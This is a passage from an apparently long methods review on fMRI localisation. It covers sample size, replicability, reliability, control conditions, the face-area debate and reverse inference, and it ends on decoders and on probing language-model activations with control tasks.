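The nucleus accumbens, a small structure involved in reward, clearly responds more to winning a gamble than to losing one, but the size of this difference has almost no linear relation to age. For the feedback task, 20 people were always enough to show an average effect, while showing the correlation with age, the easiest of the four correlations to find, took about 70.

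Cremers and colleagues found the same split in data from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of scans of young adults. In its social task, 485 people watched shapes that either interacted like living things or moved at random. With samples of 15 people, the researchers reliably found many of the main regions that responded more to the interacting shapes. They also correlated this response with agreeableness, a personality trait. The strongest correlation at any voxel in the full sample was 0.25, and with samples of 30 people they almost never found the same places.

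### How well group maps replicate

Moderate samples can be enough, but how far to trust the resulting map depends on what the researcher wants to infer from it. In *Small sample sizes reduce the replicability of task-based fMRI studies*, Turner, Paul and colleagues (2018) tested whether two groups of the same size would produce the same map. They used eleven tasks from two datasets, with 200 to 463 people per task. For each task, they drew two groups with no members in common, analysed them identically and compared the results, repeating this 500 times at each of up to eight group sizes from 16 to 121.

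Before thresholding, the maps agreed moderately well. With 36 people per group, one map explained on average just over half of the variation in the other. Agreement was much worse after a strict threshold. The researchers measured overlap as the number of voxels coloured in both maps divided by the number coloured in either. If each map has 1,000 coloured voxels and 667 of them are coloured in both, the overlap is 0.5. For clusters, the average overlap stayed below 0.5 until the groups had at least 81 people. With 36 people, more than half of the cluster peaks in one map were below the threshold in the other, and even with 121 people over 20% were.

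The groups in each comparison shared a scanner, a task and an analysis, so conditions were as favourable as they can be for replication. A real replication in another laboratory would probably do worse.

Sadil and Lindquist (2026) report more encouraging results in *From maps to models*. They treated the results from 384 people in the Human Connectome Project as the truth, drew samples of 20 to 100 people from the same data, and checked how often a sample detected the ten regions with the largest effects. For the emotion, language and motor tasks, 20 people were nearly always enough to find most of the ten. The social and working-memory tasks needed about 40 to 60 people, and the gambling and relational-reasoning tasks 60 to 80. With 40 to 60 people, the strongest peaks were also usually within 10 mm of their locations in the full group. However, if the cortex has 300–400 distinct regions,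 a typical one has a radius of roughly 8 mm, so a 10 mm error can put a peak in a neighbouring region.

Weaker peaks were much harder to locate. In samples of 20, peaks with a true d of 0.1–0.3 were on average 40 mm from the nearest peak in the sample, compared with 11 mm for peaks with a d above 0.5. Samples of fewer than 100 could also miss some of the top regions in an emotion task from the UK Biobank, a British health study with more than 40,000 usable scans.

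The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they scored different things. Turner and colleagues asked whether whole thresholded maps match, while Sadil and Lindquist mostly asked whether the strongest regions appear. Sadil and Lindquist also chose those regions from the full dataset, which gives small samples an advantage that a researcher studying a new task doesn't have. They advise caution about new effects, even large ones, found in only 40 people, because large effects were uncommon in their data and nearly absent from some tasks.

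A few dozen people can therefore be enough to show that a region responds, if the effect is strong. Showing that only this region responds takes far more people, because that claim also depends on the voxels where no effect was detected. Noble and colleagues estimate that detecting half of the voxel effects in a typical task with 80% power takes about 700 people without correcting for multiple tests, and about 3,500 with a Bonferroni correction. In a study of 30 people, failing to detect an effect in a voxel is usually weak evidence that there is none.

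### Predicting how people differ

The best-known study of the second question is *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022). It used three datasets totalling about 50,000 people, and its main analysis covered 3,928 children whose scans had little head movement. The researchers correlated 41 measures, including test scores and psychiatric symptoms, with cortical thickness and with *functional connectivity*, which is how closely the signals of two regions rise and fall together.

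The median absolute correlation was 0.01. The top 1% were above 0.06, and the largest that replicated in other children was 0.16. A correlation of 0.06 accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in a trait. The researchers also tested 86 task contrasts from the Human Connectome Project, which are closer to the usual evidence for localisation. These correlated with behaviour about as weakly as connectivity did.

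With 25 people, the 99% confidence interval around such a correlation extends 0.52 in each direction, so two laboratories can by chance draw opposite conclusions about the same population. When Marek and colleagues split the children into halves of 1,964 and required p < 0.05 in both, 25% of replications succeeded. With fewer than 500 people, about 5% did. They estimated that a study needs 2,200 people to detect the largest 1% of correlations with 80% power, or 9,500 with a Bonferroni correction.

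The paper's figures apply to correlations with traits. They do not discredit small fMRI studies in general, though readers sometimes think they do. Marek and colleagues say that averages over 25 people can accurately represent how a group's brains are organised, and that experiments which change something within a person tend to have larger effects.

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, challenged the advice to recruit thousands of people. They argued that smaller samples can be enough for brain-wide association studies if a single model combines information from the whole brain, instead of testing each location separately. Marek and colleagues had already found that such models predict traits better. The best correlation between connectivity and a measure of acquired knowledge rose from 0.16 for a single connection to 0.39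 for a model, tested on new children. Noble and colleagues estimate that whole-brain tests can detect associations with psychological traits in 100 people or fewer, whereas detecting half of the individual connections takes more than 16,000.

The criticism is fair for prediction, but it doesn't justify localisation claims. Sadil and Lindquist trained models to predict traits from connectivity in the UK Biobank and compared the weights the models gave each connection. Even with 1,000 people per sample, the weights of models trained on different samples agreed poorly for every trait. Different samples can therefore point to different parts of the brain, so a successful model is evidence that the scans contain information about the trait, but not of where that information is. Noble and colleagues also note that two studies can have equally large whole-brain effects with opposite patterns.

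Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, examined how researchers choose and measure people. In principle, if a sample includes enough people at the extremes to double the spread of the trait, a correlation of 0.06 rises to about 0.12, and the number of people needed to detect it falls by about three-quarters. But the larger correlation describes that unusual sample, and a reader who applies it to the general population will overestimate how much the region matters.

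### Scanning the same people again

A brain measure cannot predict differences between people very well if those differences change from one scan to the next. Researchers usually check this with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance between repeat scans of the same person)

An ICC of 1 means repeat scans give everyone the same score, and 0 means the scores do not distinguish one person from another. On one common scale, values below 0.4 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent. *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* reports that Elliott and colleagues (2020) combined 90 studies of fMRI tasks and found an average ICC of 0.397.

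Average activation can be reliable even when the ICC is low. Elliott and colleagues also examined people who had repeated the Human Connectome Project's social task after some months, and found ICCs from about 0.13 to 0.37 across regions, according to *Investigating the neural substrates of Antagonistic Externalizing and social-cognitive Theory of Mind*. Yet samples of 15 people were enough to find many of the main regions in the same task.

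A large group effect can have a poor ICC, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a region's response to faces averages 0.5% of baseline, true responses vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.1%, and the error in a single scan has a standard deviation of 0.15%. The ICC is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0225), or 0.31, which is poor. But d is 0.5 ÷ √0.0325, or about 2.8, and nearly everyone shows the effect. Now suppose the average is only 0.05%, and the standard deviations are 0.6% for true responses and 0.2% for error. The ICC is an excellent 0.9, but d is about 0.08, so detecting the average effect would take over 1,000 people. As Turner and colleagues point out, differences between people raise the ICC but make a group average harder to replicate. They suspect that some researchers have scanned fewer people because test–retest reliability was good.

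Subtracting conditions can lower reliability further. If two conditions each have a reliability of r, vary equally between people and correlate at c across people, the reliability of their difference is (r − c) ÷ (1 − c). With r = 0.8 and c = 0.7, this gives 0.33. The subtraction removes much of what was stable about each person, such as how strongly their blood vessels respond, and keeps the errors of both measurements. In *Reliability of the fMRI-based assessment of self-evaluation*, the separate conditions had good reliability in some areas a year later, but the contrast between judging oneself and judging others did not. But subtraction doesn't always lower reliability, and in *The YOUth cohort study*, faces minus houses was more reliable than faces minus rest.

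Elliott and colleagues found no easy way to improve reliability, which did not differ significantly with the type of task, its length, the time between scans or the way researchers had defined the region. Kragel and colleagues (2021) replied that fMRI can be highly reliable, depending on what is measured, and Noble and colleagues cite the reply in support of using patterns across many areas. An earlier meta-analysis of 13 studies found ICCs ranging from 0.16 to 0.88, with an average of 0.50, according to *The YOUth cohort study*. A researcher who wants to use a region's response as a measure of individuals should therefore find out the reliability of that region and contrast, since it might be well above or below the average over 90 studies.

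Poor reliability weakens correlations between brain measures and traits. If a brain measure has an ICC of 0.397, a true correlation of 0.3 will appear on average as 0.3 × √0.397, or 0.19, even with a perfect measure of the trait. Detecting it will take about two and a half times as many people as with a perfectly reliable brain measure. But poor reliability only partly explains the tiny correlations that Marek and colleagues found. The reliability of connectivity was 0.79 in the Human Connectome Project and 0.39 in the UK Biobank, yet in samples of equal size its correlations with cognitive ability were only slightly larger in the Human Connectome Project.

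### Few people, many hours

Some researchers scan a handful of people for many hours each, an approach known as *dense sampling*. Its advantage depends on which average the researcher is after. Suppose that people's true responses differ with a standard deviation of 0.3% of baseline, that an hour of scanning measures one person's response with an error of 0.6%, and that the laboratory can afford 40 hours. It can scan 40 people for an hour each, or four people for ten hours each. The standard errors of the population average are

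40 people: √((0.3² + 0.6²) ÷ 40) = 0.11%
4 people: √((0.3² + 0.6² ÷ 10) ÷ 4) = 0.18%

Scanning forty people gives the better estimate of the average, but the standard error for each individual is 0.6% after one hour and 0.19% after ten. A true response of 0.6% would therefore be indistinguishable from noise after one hour, but more than three standard errors from zero after ten.

A function may fall in a slightly different place in each brain. The peak of a group map can then lie where no individual's peak does, as Sadil and Lindquist note, and adding more people will not fix that. They cite estimates that the centre of an active cluster moves by only about 2–4 mm when researchers scan the same person again. Maps of individuals are reliable enough for surgeons to use in planning operations.

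Each person in such a study also serves as a replication of the others. The number of people then limits what the researcher can say about everyone else. If three people out of three have a region, the result is still compatible, at the 5% level, with a population in which only 37% of people have it. Finding the face area in 12 people out of 15 rules out anything below about 56%. (Both figures assume that the test gives the right answer for each person.)

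Dense sampling, or scanning each person for many hours, is of little use for finding correlations with traits, which requires many different people. Cremers and colleagues recommend that researchers studying differences between people consider scanning two people per hour instead of giving each person more tasks. Dense sampling also doesn't solve the problem of trivial effects, as Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues found with 100 runs per person.

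### Seventy analyses of one dataset

All the comparisons so far applied the same analysis to different people. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) instead had 70 teams analyse the same scans of 108 people, who had decided whether to accept gambles in which they could win or lose money. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses, fixed in advance. For each hypothesis, the teams had to report, yes or no, whether activity in a particular region was significantly related to some feature of the task, such as the size of the possible loss.

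No two teams analysed the data in the same way. They disagreed substantially about most of the hypotheses, and their thresholded maps overlapped little. However, each team also submitted unthresholded maps, and these were strongly positively correlated across a large cluster of teams. *Go Figure* argues that this result has received too little attention, since later papers overwhelmingly cite the study as evidence that fMRI results vary with the analyst.

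Teams can produce strongly correlated maps and still disagree about whether a region is active. Suppose t varies from voxel to voxel with a standard deviation of 2, and each team's choices shift it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. Two teams' maps will then correlate at 4 ÷ 4.25, or 0.94. But if the average t in some region is 3.1 and the threshold is also 3.1, about half the teams will report activation there and half will not. Small differences near the threshold could therefore explain much of the disagreement. They may not explain all of it, since the strong correlations held within a cluster of teams and not across all 70.

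The agreement is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because all the teams had data from the same 108 people, and therefore the same chance differences between those people and everyone else. If 70 independent studies each found t = 2 in a voxel, the combined evidence would be worth about 2 × √70, or 17, whereas the same result from 70 teams analysing the same data is still worth about t = 2. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* deals with how to combine such results, using the maps from 55 of the teams.

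A single laboratory can run a smaller version of the experiment by analysing its own data in several defensible ways and reporting all the results. Interpretability researchers have done this by repeating circuit analyses under thousands of settings. If a region's estimated effect stays between, say, d = 0.6 and d = 0.8 across these analyses, the claim does not depend on the analyst's choices, although it may still depend on the sample. If the region is significant in only half the analyses, the laboratory should report that, because readers cannot learn it from a single map.

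## Control conditions and reasoning from a region back to a function

Even if every team that analyses a dataset finds the same active region, what they can conclude about its function depends on the control condition. A contrast between faces and a blank screen includes every process involved in looking at a picture of a face, from registering the light to wondering who the person is.

The usual way to narrow this down is *cognitive subtraction*, which is older than brain scanning. Phillips (2021), in *Experimental Design*, traces it to the Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders, who applied it to reaction times. Suppose a person takes 220 milliseconds to press a button when a light comes on, and 290 when they must press only if the light is green. Subtracting gives 70 milliseconds as the time needed to tell the colour. Imaging researchers subtract activity instead of time. Ideally, the control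 task contains every step of the main task except the one of interest, so that any activity left after subtraction belongs to that step.

### Two controls, two localisations

McCarthy, Puce and colleagues (1997), in *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus*, showed that the area activated by faces depended on the control condition. Their subjects watched faces appear in a constantly changing montage of either common objects or meaningless non-objects. Faces activated the fusiform gyrus on both sides of the brain when they appeared among non-objects, but only a small region on the right when they appeared among objects.

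Using non-objects as the control removes the response to seeing any pattern, but leaves the response to recognising an object. Using objects as the control removes much of that too. When the experiment was repeated with flowers, they activated both sides of the brain when shown among non-objects and produced no activation when shown among objects. A laboratory that had used only non-objects could therefore have reported a large face region and a large, partly overlapping flower region.

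Both face maps are correct, but only the one made with objects as the control is evidence of selectivity for faces, and only relative to the objects in the montage.

### When adding a step changes the others

Subtraction relies on an assumption called *pure insertion*, that a mental step can be added to a task without changing the other steps. This assumption would fail in Donders' method if people waiting for a green light also held their hand back a little, because some of the 70 milliseconds would then come from a slower movement.

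Friston, Price and colleagues (1996), in *The Trouble with Cognitive Subtraction*, argued that pure insertion does not hold for the brain. Their example was naming an object, which requires recognising it and retrieving the sound of its name. Suppose a region in the inferotemporal cortex, on the underside of the temporal lobe, responds as follows (these numbers are invented):

| | Say "yes" | Retrieve a name |
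|---|---|---|
| Meaningless coloured shape | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Object | 0.5% | 0.9% |

A researcher who studied naming with only the coloured shapes would find a difference of zero and conclude that the region has nothing to do with names. With only the objects, the difference would be 0.4%, and the region would look like a naming area. A *factorial design* includes all four combinations, so the researcher can calculate the interaction, meaning how far the effect of one step depends on the other:

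(0.9 − 0.5) − (0.2 − 0.2) = 0.4%

If pure insertion held, this interaction would be zero. Friston and colleagues found an interaction in their own data. Retrieving names did not activate the inferotemporal regions by itself, but it strongly changed their response to objects. Friston and colleagues concluded that these regions take part in retrieving the name when a person names an object. The interaction may also arise because people look at an object more carefully when they have to name it.

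A factorial design with five steps that can each be present or absent requires 32 conditions. Every interaction estimate also contains the noise of at least four measurements, instead of the two in a simple subtraction.

A *conjunction* design replaces the single perfect control with several imperfect ones. The researcher might subtract looking at pictures from naming them, and looking at words from reading them aloud, then keep only the regions that appear in both results. Both subtractions isolate retrieving and saying a word, and a side effect peculiar to pictures is unlikely to appear with words. But a conjunction would discard the inferotemporal region in the table, because naming affects it only when there is an object. Price, Moore and Friston (1997) therefore recommend running conjunctions within a factorial design, where the interactions can reveal what the conjunction misses (*Subtractions,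 conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*).

### The fusiform face area and its controls

Kanwisher and colleagues found the face area by comparing responses to faces and common objects. They then ran further control comparisons, each with five subjects, to test a different alternative explanation in each case.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Two-tone faces or scrambled versions of them | The area responds to patches of light and dark |
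| Faces or houses, both from the front | It responds to any series of similar pictures |
| Faces with the hair concealed or hands | It responds to any part of the human body |
| Faces or hands, while the subject looks for repeats | Faces simply attract more attention |

Faces produced the stronger response each time. The paper concluded that the area is selectively involved in perceiving faces, and rejected explanations based on attention, on a general response to human or animate forms, and on telling apart members of one category. Downing, Chan and colleagues (2006), in *Domain specificity in visual cortex*, later showed scenes and 19 categories of object to 12 people, and again found that the area was selective for faces.

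No list of comparison objects can rule out an explanation based on a property that distinguishes faces from all of them. Tarr and Gauthier (2000) proposed two such differences. People usually identify a face as a particular individual but a chair only as a chair, and they have far more practice with faces than with almost anything else. On this view, the fusiform face area (FFA) distinguishes between similar members of any category in which a person is an expert, and nearly everyone is an expert in faces. The paper proposed renaming it the "flexible fusiform area", which would keep the initials.

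Their evidence came partly from bird and car experts with about 20 years of experience. The experts' right face area responded more to their own speciality. In that study, people's skill at matching birds or cars correlated at about 0.8 with the area's response to them. Other subjects trained for about ten hours to recognise *Greebles*, artificial objects with a body, several protrusions, a family and an individual name. The area responded to Greebles in trained people but not in novices. It was also more active when people judged whether a picture showed a TR3, a model of sports car, than when they judged whether the same picture showed a car.

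Kanwisher and colleagues answered these arguments in a 2006 review. They had asked people to tell apart houses that differed in their windows and doors or in the spacing between them, and faces that differed in their features or spacing. They adjusted the pictures to make the two tasks equally difficult. The area still responded about three times as strongly to faces as to houses. This is good evidence against the idea that the area handles any difficult distinction within a category, but it hardly tests the expertise account, since few people are experts on houses.

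The review's case against the expertise explanation relied on problems with the experiments. The original Greeble study defined the face area as a square more than a centimetre across, which would have included neighbouring tissue. Greebles also look rather like faces or bodies. Three later studies that used other objects found no significant training effect in the face area, although a nearby region that responds to shape did change. Of three attempts to repeat the result with real-world experts, one succeeded, one found a marginal trend and one found no effect. Even in the successful studies, the response to faces was at least twice as large as the response to the objects of expertise. Experts may also pay more attention to their own subject, which would explain why some studies found larger expertise effects outside the face area than inside it.

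*P-curving the fusiform face area* (Burns, Arnold and Bukach, 2019) later examined the p-values in all the published expertise studies. If there were no effect, and researchers reported whatever came out significant, about half the p-values below 0.05 would also be below 0.025. A real effect produces a larger share of very small values. The paper found evidence of a real effect in the right face area, so the expertise effect is hard to dismiss as a statistical accident. However, a p-curve cannot show what causes an effect, and extra attention would produce small p-values as easily as expertise.

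The Greeble experiments remain inconclusive. Brants and colleagues (2011) trained eight people and found that the face area responded more to upright Greebles than to inverted ones both before and after training. They took this to mean that people saw Greebles as faces even before training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles a result…*, replied that Brants and colleagues had used the wrong training, and that inversion is an unreliable sign of face processing because studies often find no inversion effect even for faces. They trained 16 students under two regimes, and the face area's response to Greebles rose after training only in the group that learned to classify them by gender, family and individual.

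That result fits the expertise account, but each group had eight people, so a comparison between them has 80% power only if the difference is at least about 1.5 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues chose the sample size from a larger expected effect on response times, and effects in the brain may well be smaller. A significant rise in only one group is also weak evidence that the regimes differ, because the other group may have narrowly missed the significance threshold.

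A different approach is to give people equal practice with faces and other categories. *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* reports on people who learned to recognise faces, houses and shapes converted into sound. The left face area responded to the faces, and training alone would not explain this because it covered all three categories. But most of the debate about expertise concerns the right face area.

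It is therefore well established that the area responds more strongly to faces than to any other category tested. It is still unclear whether it also performs the same function for other objects. The best test would be a larger training study that used objects that don't resemble faces, located the area in each person and kept attention equal. A later section covers evidence from brain damage and electrical stimulation that the area is needed for recognising faces.

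### Functional localisers and the language network

Researchers still use the method behind these experiments, although the argument about faces has subsided. They can now find the face area in almost everyone with a short localiser scan. Localisers for other functions work in the same way but need different controls.

For language, the standard contrast is between reading sentences and reading lists of pronounceable non-words, such as "florp" or "dask". Both involve looking at letters and sounding them out. Only sentences have word meanings, grammar and a message, so the contrast finds regions involved in some or all of these. Difficulty is unlikely to explain a stronger response to sentences, since non-words are usually harder to read and remember, and regions that respond to effort tend to respond more strongly to the non-words.

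The researcher then takes broad brain areas where most people respond to language, and within each area picks, say, the 10% of a person's voxels with the largest difference in response between sentences and non-words. To avoid circular analysis, the researcher chooses the voxels using one run and measures their responses in another, then swaps the runs and averages the results.

Defining regions separately in each person avoids a false overlap that group averages can create. Suppose that at one location in the standard template, 40% of people have tissue that responds to sentences but not arithmetic, 40% have tissue that responds to arithmetic but not sentences, and the rest have tissue that responds to neither. If each response is a 1% signal change, the group average is 0.4% for both, and the location appears to serve both functions even though it doesn't in any individual.

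Arithmetic and music are good further tests because, like sentences, they arrange elements according to rules. If a supposed language region handled rules or structure of any kind, it should respond to them. Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher reported in 2011 that language regions identified separately in each participant responded little or not at all to arithmetic, music, or tasks requiring working memory or cognitive control. This result makes explanations based on general reasoning or effort much less plausible, but it does not show which step of language each region performs, because the sentences and non-words compared to identify the regions differ in several ways at once.

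Friston and others objected in 2006 that a localiser is just a few conditions from a larger factorial design. A region found by comparing sentences with non-words during silent reading might behave differently when people have to answer questions, and a separate localiser scan cannot detect that interaction. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher, defending localisers in the same journal, replied that the two methods are compatible, because a researcher can find the region first and then run a factorial experiment inside it. That seems right, but it doesn't help with regions that respond only to a combination of conditions, such as one that responds in neither localiser condition. An analysis limited to localised regions will miss these, so a study should also report a whole-brain map.

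A region's response may also depend on the particular materials used. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have dealt with this for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think or want. The standard localiser compares stories about a person who holds a false belief to stories about a picture that contains false information. Both require the reader to keep track of something untrue, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind. Economic games and stories about moral intentions activate the same region, which would be surprising if it responded only to some peculiarity of the false-belief stories.

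A localiser can also merge two regions into one. Several studies found that the face area responded strongly to headless bodies, which seemed to contradict its selectivity for faces. The Kanwisher group rescanned the area with voxels of 1.4 × 1.4 × 2 mm, about a ninth of the volume of the more usual 3 × 3 × 4 mm. They found two adjacent regions, one that responded to faces but not bodies and one that did the reverse. This supported the claim of face selectivity, but it also showed that the original localiser had included part of a body area. *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition in the human visual system* notes that other high-resolution studies have again linked the area to expertise, or found several centres in it that respond to different things.

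### Reasoning backwards from activity

Researchers often treat activity in a brain region as a sign that a function associated with that region is taking place. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), called this *reverse inference* and wrote that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, used it to explain unexpected activations. In one of his examples, researchers scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, when mothers suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding.

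This does not follow logically, because the striatum may be active for other reasons. It can still be evidence, and Poldrack used Bayes' rule to work out how much. If X is the mental process and A is activity in the region, then

P(X | A) = P(A | X) × P(X) ÷ [P(A | X) × P(X) + P(A | not X) × P(not X)]

P(X) is the probability, judged before seeing the scan, that the task involves the process. P(A | X) is how often the region is active when the process occurs, and P(A | not X) is how often it is active otherwise. Researchers usually leave out P(A | not X).

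Poldrack estimated these figures for Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe long associated with language. BrainMap, a database of published imaging results, then held 3,222 comparisons from 749 papers. He counted how many reported activity within a cube 20 mm across, centred on a point in Broca's area:

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |

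P(A | X) = 166 ÷ 869 = 0.191
P(A | not X) = 199 ÷ 2,353 = 0.085

If the researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the task involves language, activity in the cube raises this to

0.191 × 0.5 ÷ (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

The *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the two rates, measures the strength of the evidence. Here it is 0.191 ÷ 0.085, or about 2.3. By a common convention, values between 1 and 3 are weak evidence, 3 to 10 moderate and above 10 strong. Activity in the region is therefore only weak evidence for the function, even though the association between them is one of the most famous in neuroscience.

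The initial probability also matters, and it is often low, because researchers tend to use reverse inference for processes that the task was not designed to involve. If it is 10%, the same activity raises it only to 20%. A lack of activity is also weak evidence. It lowers a 50% probability only to 47%, because more than four-fifths of the language comparisons didn't report activity in the cube either.

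Activity in a region that responds to many tasks is weaker evidence for any one process. According to *Appendix G* of Andy's Brain Book, about 20% of imaging studies find activity in the anterior cingulate, an area near the middle of the brain that researchers have linked to pain, conflict, surprise and much else. If it is active in 20% of tasks that do not involve pain, the Bayes factor for pain is at most 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, even if every painful task activates it. If 40% of painful tasks activate it, which is more realistic, the factor is 2. For strong evidence, a region must be active in fewer than 10% of the tasks that do not involve the process.

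These rates also depend on how much data each study collected. The massive averaging experiments showed that, with enough scanning, almost every region becomes significantly active in almost every task. P(A | X) and P(A | not X) would then both approach 1, and so would the Bayes factor. A reverse inference based on whether a region is "active" would therefore become worthless as the data improved, unless the researcher also considered how strongly the region responded.

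Smaller regions give better evidence. With a 4 mm cube at the same point, Poldrack's Bayes factor rose to 4.5, and with a 40 mm cube it fell to 1.7. What people usually call Broca's area has about the volume of a 27 mm cube, so a paper that only reports activation "in Broca's area" is probably near the weak end of that range. Defining regions in individuals may also help, because a large cube on a standard template can include both language tissue and neighbouring tissue that responds to many other tasks.

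People outside the laboratory have used reverse inference less carefully. Poldrack's *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* quotes a 2007 article about American voters, which said that pictures of the politician Fred Thompson increased activity in the inferior frontal cortex, "a brain structure associated with empathy". That region also contains Broca's area, so the voters could equally have been thinking of words to describe him.

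Behaviour can provide better evidence than imaging. In a study of moral dilemmas, Greene and colleagues inferred from brain activity that personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, involve more emotion than impersonal ones. They also found that people took longer to approve of the act than to reject it in personal dilemmas, but longer to reject it in impersonal ones. If such behavioural evidence raises the initial probability that emotion is involved to 80%, imaging evidence with a Bayes factor of 2.3 raises it to 90%, though most of the support then comes from the behaviour. Poldrack (2008) suggests using reverse inference mainly to prompt further studies.

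Henson (2006) described *forward inference*, a way to use scans to compare theories without first knowing what each region does. It applies when one theory implies that two tasks involve different processes and another implies that they don't. If the tasks produce qualitatively different patterns of activity, this favours the first theory. The tasks still need good controls, because a difference in what people see or how hard they try could also change the pattern.

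### Larger databases

Poldrack's calculation used categories that people had assigned to each experiment. Neurosynth, a later database, automatically collects the locations of activity reported in thousands of articles and the words those articles use. A researcher can look up a region to see which terms are unusually common in studies that report activity there, or look up a term to see the regions associated with it. This makes the missing rate, P(A | not X), much easier to estimate. Andy's Brain Book suggests looking up the amygdala, which brings up more than 1,500 studies. The first ten cover fear, emotional faces, trustworthiness, and pleasant and unpleasant experiences.

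A large database makes it easy to confuse a reliable association with a selective one. Suppose a region is active in 25% of 1,000 studies that mention pain and in 20% of 10,000 that do not. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the Bayes factor is only 1.25. A map of significant associations would mark the region as associated with pain, although activity there is very weak evidence that a person is in pain.

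The words in an article are also an imperfect record of what people did in the scanner. Some terms are common because a topic is fashionable. Researchers who find activity in the amygdala may discuss fear because they have read that it processes fear, and the database then counts their speculation as further evidence for the link. Collecting more articles would not correct this, because the new ones would contain the same kind of speculation.

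There is also no agreed list of mental processes. BrainMap divided cognition into broad headings such as attention, memory, language, music and reasoning, which Poldrack considered too coarse for most psychological theories. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) discuss building an *ontology*, a formal description of a field's concepts and how they relate. Without one, a region can look unselective because the categories are wrong. For example, a region that tracked the order of items might be active in studies of language, music and memory, and a database would list it as having many functions even though it had only one.

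## Decoding from brains and probing models

Poldrack's estimate for Broca's area used only whether the area was active in each experiment. A *decoder* uses far more of the data. It is a classifier, a program that learns from examples to predict labels, and it takes the activity of many voxels at once as input. Interpretability researchers apply the same method to a neural network's activations and call the classifier a *probe*. Researchers in both fields usually rely on these classifiers to support the claim that a part of the system carries information about X.

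### One procedure for brains and models

A researcher records activity while a person looks at pictures of faces and houses, or while a language model reads harmful and harmless prompts. The researcher sets some of these cases aside, trains the classifier on the rest, and then checks how often it predicts the right label for the cases it has not seen. Most decoders and probes are linear, which means that they give each voxel or unit a weight and compute

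score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where each x is the activity of one voxel or unit. A score above zero means "face" and a score below zero means "house".

A decoder can distinguish two categories even when a simple contrast shows no difference between them. Suppose one voxel's signal rises by 0.8% for faces and 0.4% for houses, and its neighbour does the reverse. Their average is 0.6% for both categories, so the region shows no overall preference. But the first voxel minus the second is +0.4% for faces and −0.4% for houses. If each voxel varies independently from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 0.5%, the sign of this difference identifies the category correctly about 71% of the time. Averaging the difference over ten such pairs raises this to about 96%.

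In 2001, Haxby and colleagues used patterns like these to question how local the brain's responses to objects are. They scanned people who were looking at faces, houses, cats and several kinds of manufactured object, and split each person's data in half. A category's pattern in one half usually resembled the same category's pattern in the other half more than it resembled a different category's. This held even after they removed the voxels that responded most strongly to the category. Information about faces therefore also exists outside the face area, although that area can still be selective for faces.

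Testing on new cases is essential, because a linear classifier with 100 voxels can normally separate 40 pictures into any two groups, even random ones. The new cases also must not repeat incidental differences between the groups in the training data. If all the harmful prompts begin "How do I make", a probe can score perfectly by detecting that phrase, and testing it on more prompts with the same opening will not reveal the mistake. In brain imaging, slow drifts in the scanner's signal can similarly inflate a classifier's score unless the test cases come from a separate run.

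A probe's accuracy should also be compared with that of always guessing the most common label, which is 90% if 90% of the prompts are harmless. When two labels are equally common, an accuracy of 59% on 100 test cases is enough for p < 0.05 (one-sided), and 51% is enough on 10,000. As with activation maps, the effect size (here the accuracy) is more informative than the p-value.

High accuracy on a good test set shows that the activity differs between the two kinds of case in a way that this classifier can detect, but not that the region computed the difference. A complex enough classifier could learn to tell faces from houses using the retina's activity, but nobody would say that the retina recognises faces. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, make the same point about language models. If the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible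 enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's *control tasks* measure how much a probe can learn without help from the model. One of their real tasks was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a singular noun, a past-tense verb and so on, using 45 tags. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Dog" might become a preposition wherever it appeared. The model cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They then defined

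probe selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Despite the shared name, this is largely unrelated to the selectivity of a brain region, which compares responses to different inputs. The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
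| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Most English words usually keep the same part of speech from one sentence to the next, so a probe that had only memorised each word's usual tag would also score well. Adding a second hidden layer left the probe's selectivity almost unchanged, at 4.2. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

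Their other task was to predict which word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word was randomly assigned to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, and it kept that assignment wherever it appeared. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real grammar and 93.0% on the control version.

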